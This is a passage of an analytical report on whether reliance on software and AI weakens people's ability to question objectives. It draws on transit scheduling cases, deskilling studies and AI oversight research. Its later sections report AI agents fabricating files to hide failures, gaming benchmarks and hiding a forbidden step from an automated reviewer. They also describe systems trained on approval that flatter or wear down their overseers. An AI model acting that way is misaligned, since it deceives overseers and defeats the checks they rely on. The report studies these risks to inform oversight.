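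Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that a senior district official accused the lead auditor of trying to "grandstand". The superintendent, Marty Pollio, later accepted most of the findings but called some inaccurate, according to WHAS11, a local television station. The parties disagree most about who caused the delay. The exclusion of the coordinators matters more to this report, and the district's own staff explained it to Prismatic Services.

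Software had not eroded the coordinators' skills. The district tested routing software in the 1990s and bought another program in 2015, but it never fully adopted either, so its staff still built most routes by hand. The older system also had serious faults, such as letting buses drop students off as much as 55 minutes before school started. Prismatic Services thought the department lacked expertise in routing, so although the coordinators could recognize a bad system within days, they probably could not have designed a good one with 200 fewer routes.

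The problem was still hard to fix after people recognized it. When the auditors visited 12 schools on January mornings in 2024, at least one bus arrived after school started at ten of them. The district then decided to stop busing students to magnet schools the following year.

### Why the loudest cases mislead

| | Gap | Netherlands Railways | Boston schools | Louisville schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
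| Stated objective | Match labor to forecast sales | More punctual trains, few duties | Cheaper busing, later starts for teenagers | Fewer drivers, later starts for teenagers, shorter rides |
| What the plan neglected | The cost of irregular shifts | Variety, and a fair share of unpleasant work | Disruption for families of younger children | Reliable boarding times and actual ridership |
| Who objected first | Store managers | Drivers and conductors | Parents | Route coordinators and principals |
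| When | In the study's first interviews | Months before the rules took effect | Within weeks of seeing the new times | About three weeks before school opened |
| What changed | A few scheduling policies, some of which Gap later loosened | New rules that included variety, 18 months after the old ones began | The district dropped the new times | The district cut busing to magnet schools |
| Better understood before the software? | Unknown | Duties were more varied, perhaps by accident | No sign of it | Staff could judge routes, but the old ones were poor too |

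The people affected by the schedules objected first in all four cases. Outside researchers played a major part only at Gap, where they measured a cost that store managers had already described. In Minnesota's paratransit service, though, researchers found a contract flaw that riders could hardly have noticed, because it cost the agency money without delaying anyone's van.

Institutions may notice bad objectives themselves more often than published cases suggest, because quiet corrections are less likely to be written up than public failures. Suppose organizations choose 100 bad objectives. Their planners correct 80 before anyone suffers, and the other 20 lead to strikes, protests or stranded children. If half of the failures but only one in 40 of the corrections are written up, there will be ten published failures and two published corrections. A reader would think planners missed five out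 of six bad objectives, when they had actually caught four out of five. UPS's early correction is known mainly because its staff wrote an article for a prize competition.

The record can also miss people who notice a problem but have little power. Boston's old school start times may have burdened some families for years without causing a public dispute. A study that counts protests will therefore find the objectives that hurt influential people, but it can miss those that hurt people with less power.

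At Gap and in Louisville, the objections came from the organizations' own staff, so at least some people inside could still question the plan. Their superiors didn't ask them or didn't believe them. This fits the rival explanation that staff can see the problem but have no power to act.

Software may still have contributed by changing whom managers trusted. Gap's headquarters considered its program scientific and its store managers emotional, and some staff in Louisville doubted that the route coordinators could be objective. An institution like this can lose the ability to question its objectives even though its employees still can. But retailers' headquarters have often planned staffing with little input from stores, and Louisville's departments tended to work separately, so these organizations may not have listened to employees much better before they adopted the software.

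None of the four cases shows people forgetting what a good schedule looks like. The Dutch planners had used their software for about a year when the crews went on strike, and Louisville's coordinators had barely used theirs. Gap's managers were still rewriting the software's schedules every week, which kept them in practice. People would be most likely to lose this knowledge where a program has run for many years and nobody edits its plans, and a bad objective there might go unchallenged.

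## Do people who work with modern AI lose the skills needed to check it?

Gap and Netherlands Railways never tested what their staff could do without the software. Researchers have recently begun running such tests on people who use modern AI, mostly doctors and programmers. The results are often called "deskilling", a word that covers three different effects. People may lose a skill they once had. They may never acquire it, because AI did the work they would have learned from. Or they may still have the skill but not use it while AI is present. The distinction matters because a doctor who has only stopped looking carefully can start again immediately, without the training needed by one who never learned what to look for.

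### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centers were part of a trial, so they used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

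Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already acquired the skill, and they may not have lost it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which sounds more like a change of habit than an inability to recognize an adenoma.

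The patients had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more people from their waiting lists. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. This was fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, although earlier trials had put the benefit of AI at about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues infer that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit by comparing AI-assisted doctors with unassisted doctors whom AI had already made worse at finding adenomas. However, if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without the AI.

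One center accounts for much of the drop. Its detection rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, though the researchers acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to fall back toward the average anyway. At the other three centers combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

The closest thing to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

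| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller loss is still possible.

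The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may wear off once people stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't measurably help them. They would then have kept practising the skill throughout.

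The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. By the last phase they were about 17 months further into the study and might have been expected to improve with practice, so a flat result could mean that AI had prevented some learning. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster, though other things could have changed over the three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. That seems right, because the Polish result justifies a randomized trial but is too weak to show that AI makes experienced doctors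 lose their skill at finding adenomas.

### Programmers who never learned the library

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of Python code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

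*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. This makes the experiment more relevant to checking AI's work than the colonoscopy studies, which tested whether doctors could manage without AI.

Shen and Tamkin think the unaided programmers learned from their mistakes. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them without AI. The unaided group learned more even though four of its 26 members didn't finish the second task in time. The AI group was not significantly faster overall, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

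Seven programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are very small, and because people chose their own approach, the difference may partly reflect who was keener to learn. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and the participants had no reason to expect to need Trio again.

Shen and Tamkin predicted that people would learn even less from coding agents, which edit the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea. They randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code, then asked them to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. The agent group built more accurate websites in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. With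 the agent, novices produced websites as accurate as those of more skilled students, so a teacher who graded only the websites could not have told which students were more skilled.

The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started with better code. Among students whose first websites were equally good, the agent users did worse. This comparison is less reliable, because anyone who built an equally good website without the agent was probably already a stronger programmer.

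The comprehension questions may also exaggerate the problem. Half of them tested whether students remembered their code. Students could see only short extracts while answering, whereas someone reviewing code at work can see all of it.

### When AI help did less harm

The design of the tool can make a large difference. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who used it did 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. A tutor designed to make students work through the problems raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. Tsipursky also cites a workplace study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI's help.

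The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. When help cost less, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People probably ask for more help when they are struggling, so the help may not explain all of the difference.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a pattern in their practice records that suggested AI use. Among users with no link to two elite competitions, those who showed more of this pattern tended to improve more slowly. But among newer users who had reached one of those competitions, those who shifted more toward the pattern tended to perform better without AI. The researchers suggest that qualifying rounds screen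 out people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better. If so, an employer that looked only at its best programmers might conclude that AI builds skill, even if AI had kept many others from getting that far. The study inferred AI use from the practice records, so the pattern may have other causes.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies a gap that all of these studies leave. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage data covers huge numbers of people but does not show whether they learn anything. The paper does not argue that AI is already eroding learning at scale, because nobody has the data to establish that.

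### Skills that people have but don't use

Other experiments look at what people do while AI is helping them. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which physicians looking for breast cancer detected less when they expected AI support. These results suggest that the doctors paid less attention, but can't show whether they would have performed worse if the AI had been permanently removed.

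*Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, a 2026 experiment, found that AI assistance made no difference to how well people understood pieces of code. The assistance slowed their responses by 11.2% on a reaction-time test of mental workload, but they did not report working harder. They were apparently putting in more effort for the same understanding without noticing, which complicates the idea that people relax when AI helps. This is also a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how AI has affected their work.

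### What AI company staff say about themselves

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies is of this kind. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By June, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Nolan (2026).

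*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) draws on a survey of 132 Anthropic employees and interviews with 53. Some said their skills were fading. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand used to teach them how the whole system worked, but Claude now took them straight to the problem. Another worried more about being able to supervise AI safely than about being able to work without it. Others weren't concerned, including one who said the lost skills could come back if needed. Some deliberately practised without Claude.

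These are all self-reports, and the staff could be overestimating or underestimating how much they have forgotten. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer.

Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. The number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions spent designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. The increase in planning sessions may matter most for the ability to question objectives, because planning is when people decide what a program should do. But discussing a plan with Claude could also help them spot a bad goal, and the figures don't show who made the decisions.

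Claude now does much of the checking as well. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that a team of Claude instances reviews proposed changes and catches "pretty much every bug", although a human still approves the changes. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's estimate that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Whatever checks the company used at the time had missed those bugs, so they were probably harder to find than most. Anthropic could measure what human approval adds by planting faults that Claude's review misses and counting how many the approvers catch.

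### Has anyone tested the ability to question an objective?

| Evidence | Effect it bears on | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Loss of skill, or less careful work, while AI use continues | Fallback |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Loss that lasts after AI is gone | Fallback |
| Shen and Tamkin | Never acquiring a skill | Checking |
| Balepur and colleagues | Never coming to understand one's own code | Checking and fallback |
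| School mathematics and logic puzzles | Never acquiring a skill | Fallback |
| *When the Scaffold Stays On* | Slower growth in skill | Fallback |
| *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* | Use of a skill while AI is present | Checking |
| Anthropic's staff study | Self-reports of lost skill and missed learning | None tested |

None of these studies tests whether people lose the ability to question objectives. The programmers were told what their code had to do, and nobody asked them whether it was worth doing. The colonoscopy studies also took their objective as given, although doctors argue about it. Pedersen and colleagues mention the criticism that AI mainly helps doctors find tiny growths that are very unlikely to become cancer. A detection rate counts these growths the same as dangerous ones. Researchers could ask whether doctors who use AI are less likely to see this as a problem.

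The nearest thing to evidence is a survey of more than 70 senior executives by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. According to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026), half of them said critical skills were eroding in their organizations, and the skills fading fastest included problem framing and solution evaluation. Problem framing is close to what this report calls questioning capacity. But the survey records executives' impressions, and executives may be poorly placed to judge, as Gap's headquarters was.

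A better test would give long-term AI users and non-users the same plans, some of them built on a subtly wrong objective. Suppose a large transport provider is introducing AI planning and randomly chooses which offices get it first. Two years later, planners from both groups review 12 plans for taking patients to and from a clinic, without AI:

- Four plans are sound.
- Four break a stated constraint, for example by putting five passengers in a van with four seats.
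- Four meet every constraint and score well on the stated objective, but the objective is wrong. One might penalize late arrivals at the clinic and ignore how long patients wait to go home, although the background papers mention that many are exhausted after treatment.

The researchers would ask the planners whether they would approve each plan and what they would change, without telling them to look for errors. A planner would get credit for noticing a wrong objective only by naming what it left out. The plans with overfull vans would test how well planners can check a plan, and the sound plans would identify people who object to everything. The answers should be confidential, since some planners may see a problem but prefer not to tell their employer.

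Testing everyone before the rollout as well would show whether experienced planners had lost an ability. Separately comparing people hired afterwards would show whether newcomers were failing to acquire it. Some planners could also review the plans with AI available, to check whether they still have the ability but stop using it when AI can help.

The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose non-users notice 60% of the wrong objectives and users notice 45%. If noticing one is moderately correlated with noticing another (0.3), the researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to keep the non-users from using AI for two years. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, even though the sessions were short.

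If AI users caught the overfull vans as often as non-users but overlooked the waiting patients more often, that would be good evidence that AI had specifically weakened their ability to question objectives. If both groups overlooked the patients most of the time, much as the students in Bond and colleagues' study overlooked many of their own objectives, the provider would have a serious problem, but AI wouldn't have caused it.

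## What does this evidence imply for overseeing advanced AI?

The worry about dispatchers has a close counterpart in AI safety. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseeing an AI system requires people who can recognize a bad objective.
2. People keep that ability by doing the work themselves.
3. AI is taking over the work.
4. Oversight will therefore weaken as people rely on AI more.

The premise that AI is taking over the work has the best support. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and AI systems have begun doing AI safety research.

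Oversight does also need people who can recognize a bad objective, but they don't have to have done the work themselves. Boston's parents had never planned a bus route, and the researchers who found the flaw in Metro Mobility's contract needed only billing records and arithmetic. Recognizing the problem isn't enough, either, as Louisville's route coordinators discovered. The need for people who can recognize a bad objective is greatest when those it hurts can't see the cause. Unlike a parent who notices a 7 a.m. start time, a patient won't notice that an AI analyzed a drug trial with the wrong goal.

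The weakest premise is that people keep the ability to question an objective by doing the work themselves. The accountants who stopped calculating depreciation failed to notice a missing step, and programmers who used AI did worse on questions about finding errors. Both results concern the ability to check work, and nobody has shown that people who give up a task lose the ability to question its goal. The students in Bond and colleagues' study overlooked about half of their own objectives without using any software. The best support for the premise comes from UPS, where the team worked out what its first routing model lacked partly by building routes by hand.

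People can also learn some of what they need for overseeing an AI by doing it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, paid online workers to accept or override an AI's verdicts on objects passing down a simulated assembly line. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They never learned to judge the objects themselves, but when the AI's errors followed a simple pattern, such as failing on small circles, they learned when to override it. When it also made errors outside the pattern, they barely improved, and only about half of them chose the best action. The workers were told after every decision whether they had been right, but people who suspect an objective is wrong rarely get such feedback.

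### Losing control without losing skill

Several arguments for worrying about oversight would hold even if nobody's skills declined. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A police force can try a thousand tactics and keep the ones that reduce reported crime, but this isn't a way to prevent crime, because some tactics reduce reports by discouraging victims from coming forward. Machine learning makes this trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

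Christiano expects that people will at first notice and fix measures that stop tracking what they care about. For example, paratransit researchers replaced the industry's usual measure when they saw that it penalized shared rides, although the new one rewarded detours. Eventually, Christiano argues, the system becomes too complicated for people to fix by reasoning about it, so they have to rely on more trial and error, guided by yet another measure. This could happen even if human judgment is as good as ever.

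In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that this middle stage would not last. People whose AI was fairly well aligned, so that it did roughly what they intended, would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage. People who had lost the power to do that would lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But in the failures he thought most likely, AI systems would avoid obvious harms for a long time, and people could see what was wrong only by understanding facts too complicated for anyone. Transit agencies faced a mild form of this problem, because they could see that a service had collapsed but not that its vans were wasting 5% of their hours.

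*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is more about people's bargaining power than their judgment. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

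The Dutch rail strike illustrates this dependence. Management reconsidered its rules after crews stopped work. Driverless trains would have eliminated the crews' monotonous duties, but they would also have left nobody able to stop the trains over any other bad objective. This is the "no power to act" explanation on the scale of a whole society, and retraining the overseers would not help.

Kulveit and colleagues expect skill to decline even before AI takes over a task, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to be scheduling buses in five years has little reason to learn scheduling now, and an employer has little reason to teach it. They also expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies without it, and AI labor to become too fast and complex for people to oversee closely. They argue from incentives but don't measure how strong each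 incentive is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind treat oversight as a management problem. They note that tasks differ in how easily anyone can verify the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who wrote it. Open-ended research requires either a worker whom people already trust or a lot of expensive checking.

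Another question is how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee. If an expert needs 20 minutes to review a piece of work properly, they can review 24 pieces in an eight-hour day spent on nothing else. Ten agents that each finish 12 pieces a day produce 120, so the expert can review a fifth of them properly or spend 4 minutes on each. Practice might make the expert faster, but probably not five times faster.

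Tomašev and colleagues borrow another idea from management theory, the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions a worker will follow without thinking about them. Current AI systems will carry out almost anything that doesn't violate a safety rule. When agents delegate to other agents, a mistaken goal can pass down the whole chain without an objection. At Gap and in Louisville, the employees who objected were the ones who had to make the plan work. An organization that replaces such employees with compliant AI also loses their objections, even if the AI has the information to raise the same points.

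### When approval becomes the target

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) come closest to the original argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an AI agent has to approve a stream of actions while pursuing their own goal, and after enough harmless requests they stop reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

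This could also affect the AI, because companies often train and evaluate agents using people's reactions, including whether they approve of the output. Suppose an overseer rejects 20 of every 100 plans when alert but only 5 when tired. The approval rate rises from 80% to 95% although the plans are no better. If the company treats approval as success, training may favor whatever made the overseer less careful, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Gap's sales forecasts had a similar flaw, because sales lost to understaffing one year made low staffing look right the next.

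Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't report measuring it in a deployed system. Much of their evidence that skills decline comes from self-reports and studies of automation in general, and the recent experiments on doctors and programmers have had more mixed results. Their case is stronger for fatigue and complacency, which can set in within hours without any loss of skill.

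Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorize actions during a long and fast-moving task. This makes oversight harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn it, and Bansal's workers did learn when the errors were regular enough. Mitchell and colleagues are more convincing when they doubt that better explanations will solve the problem. People rarely read explanations in detail, and the accountants seldom looked at theirs.

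### Yearly loss rates without a sound source

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts a number on how fast institutions lose the ability to challenge AI. The paper imagines governments that concentrate on visible crises and hand more and more decisions to very capable AI systems. In slightly simplified notation, its main equation is

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t).$$

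Here $C_t$ is people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions they delegate. $U_t$ is 1 if they don't use that capacity during the year and 0 if they do. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09. A government that delegates everything and never uses its capacity therefore loses 17% of what remains each year, which leaves 47% after four years and about 6% after fifteen. With these rates, Sahoo reports a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

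The paper cites a source for each rate, but several of the sources don't support the rates given. For example, it cites Bansal and colleagues as finding that people's accuracy in correcting AI falls by 10–15% a month. Their study contains no monthly or yearly rate, and the workers in it generally got better at correcting the AI.

Sahoo also cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009) for a 10–20% monthly loss of complex skills. That article argues against the idea that short-term memories fade simply because time passes. It isn't about professional skills.

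The paper cites Argote and Miron-Spektor (2011), in *Organizational Learning*, for the claim that manufacturers lose 5–15% of their operational knowledge when they outsource a function. That article's abstract describes a theoretical framework and mentions neither outsourcing nor a rate of loss. The paper also cites *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity* for a figure on what organizations lose when people change roles, though the title suggests a different subject.

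The paper also has arithmetic problems. It converts monthly skill losses of 5–20% into a yearly loss of 8–12%, but someone who loses 10% of their remaining skill every month loses 72% of the original skill in a year. It then tests its theory on the US federal budget and reports that \$150 billion of spending on prevention in 2007 was about 86% of all federal spending, but the federal government spent more than \$2 trillion that year.

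Correcting the rates would not fix the conclusion, because the equation has no term for learning, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Sahoo tries slower and faster rates, which move the point of no return to anywhere between 8 and 50 years, and is reassured that it always arrives. But the equation rules out recovery at every rate. One of the paper's charts describes capacity recovering after major reforms, which the published equation doesn't allow. Real organizations do relearn things, as the accounting firm did in about two years.

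Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain. The verbal argument could be partly right, since a government that sees deliberation as a delay may stop paying for people who can do it. But 8% or 9% a year is not a measured rate of institutional skill loss. The better measurements, from aircraft, ambulances and shipyards, vary widely, and none of them measures the ability to question an objective.

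### Where routing software is a poor guide

Unlike routing software, advanced AI can help fix a bad objective. Given the 24 paratransit trips in the invented example, a language model could suggest phoning the twelve shoppers to offer them a shared bus, even though the departure times were supposed to be fixed. It could criticize an objective that ignores waiting, propose another and explain the trade-offs between them. It couldn't tell from the trip data whether an agency's riders hate waiting, but it could ask. An agency that had lost all its design knowledge might do better with such a model than it ever did with a skilled night scheduler.

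The same abilities allow an AI to influence what its overseers see. A routing program doesn't write the riders' complaints, so a late van leaves evidence that the program can't alter. But an AI agent may write code, the tests for it and the report on the results. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes how a system trained to earn good ratings might flatter the people who rate it, exploit their tests or falsify logs to hide its errors. If people catch a minor trick and penalize it, the system may learn to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught, and Christiano doesn't think anyone knows which is more likely. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't get.

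In some fields there will be no human expertise to lose. Christiano remarks that most people have no idea what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse, but trust that somebody does. In the future Christiano describes, AI systems design and run the warehouses, and perhaps nobody knows what goes on inside them. People would then judge the systems mainly by their results and leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems. Christiano doesn't consider this bad in itself and expects it even if things go well, but people would have to trust all of those systems at once.

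Overseers of a field that no person has ever understood would be more like the many transit agencies that had probably never known how to design an efficient service. They would have no understanding to lose, so skill erosion would be the wrong diagnosis. Regular practice can preserve skills people already have, but it couldn't teach these overseers how the field works.

### Who can still judge AI research?

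AI safety research is a good place to look for early signs of these problems, because AI is taking over some of the work while experienced researchers are still around to judge it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. They asked experienced researchers to score the proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Keeping only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

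That is about 55 pairs out of 92. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several coin flippers would manage it more often.

So experienced researchers still seem to judge proposals better than AI does. However, the test measures agreement with other researchers, who could share a mistaken view of what matters. Its designers also selected judgments that people felt sure about, so human agreement on a random pair of proposals would probably be lower. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. A better but much slower test would fund both proposals in each pair and see which produced more useful results.

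*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers research more broadly. It gave six language models the literature up to 2025 in four fields, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models took up similar topics but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Like Amazon's routing competition, which scored a route by how closely it matched the driver's, this comparison doesn't show whether a proposal that differs from what people did is worse or better.

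The designers therefore also had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but this is still evidence that they can judge a proposal by more than its presentation. An overseer who had lost that ability would presumably be most impressed by how well a proposal is written, which is what AI imitates best.

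AI does much better when people have already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing and testing training methods and building on one another's results. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours.

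The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so people may no longer be needed to choose promising methods for this kind of problem.

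People were still needed to choose the tests. The agents worked to raise a score that combined three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each fault. If $c_i$ is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves on benchmark $i$, the score for $n$ benchmarks is

$$(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}.$$

A method that achieves 80% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks and 5% on a fourth scores 0.40, while an ordinary average would give it 0.61. The formula keeps an agent from neglecting any benchmark on the list, but a harm that no benchmark measures doesn't affect the score. The choice of benchmarks also mattered in practice, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalize well.

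Chen and colleagues see this as a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods and people refine them. They contrast it with research where success is hard to measure and flawed human judgment could let an AI's errors through. In terms of the three capacities, tests can replace much of the checking, but people still have to question what the tests measure. Researchers who do this today learned what matters by doing the kind of work the agents are taking over. None of the deskilling studies has established whether their successors will need the same experience.

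The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The researchers excluded these runs, but any cheating they missed would remain in the results.

An AI company's account of its own safety also needs expert judges. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers three threats: AI systems pursuing the wrong goals in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic modeled the first most formally. The list isn't exhaustive, so while specialists can check the reasoning about each threat, somebody also has to ask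 which threats are missing.

### Could an AI assistant replace the lost skill?

The best reply to this argument is that overseers can use AI too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models could help with scalable oversight, the problem of keeping AI systems aligned once they are smarter than people. An AI assistant could read every log, break a long plan into steps and argue against each one. The human overseer would then judge the arguments without reconstructing the work.

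With an assistant's help, someone who knows what a service is for may be able to question its objective without much practice at the work. Bond and colleagues' experiments support this possibility, because the students recognized objectives they had overlooked as soon as they saw them on a list. If people find it hard to think of a missing objective but easy to recognize one, an assistant could suggest objectives for them to judge. A transit manager who has never scheduled a van may not think of patients waiting to go home after treatment, but needs no scheduling experience to see that they matter once an assistant mentions them.

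The reply depends on what the assistant is trying to do. An assistant trained on overseers' approval may learn to raise the objections they enjoy hearing and leave out the ones that would delay a project. A company that sells both the planning system and the assistant has a reason to make the assistant easy to satisfy. Even an honest developer has to decide what counts as a serious omission. An assistant that checked Louisville's bus routes against AlphaRoute's summary of the district's objective would have missed whatever the summary left out.

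The assistant also has to make different mistakes from the system it is checking. Suppose 100 of an institution's plans have a bad objective, and the assistant catches 90% of them, leaving 10. If the two systems have similar training and both overlook the same half of the bad plans, the assistant misses those 50 and a tenth of the rest, leaving 55. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the automated reviewer ran on the same Claude model as the agents whose code it approved. That doesn't prove that they shared blind spots, but a test of the reviewer would have to look for them.

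Someone therefore has to set the assistant's objective and test whether it works, but this doesn't require an endless series of assistants, each checking the last. A small group of experts could test an assistant on plans with known faults, and thousands of institutions could then use it, which is much easier than keeping experts at every institution. Shulman hopes that fairly well-aligned AI will help people build better-aligned AI. This could work in a similar way, as long as people start while they can still tell whether each version is an improvement.

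Judging research still depends on people with experience. TASTE's labels come from researchers who learned to assess proposals by doing research. If AI does most of that research ten years from now, the people who label proposals for a future version may have learned what a good proposal looks like from the AI they are supposed to be testing.

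## What helps an institution keep the ability to question objectives?

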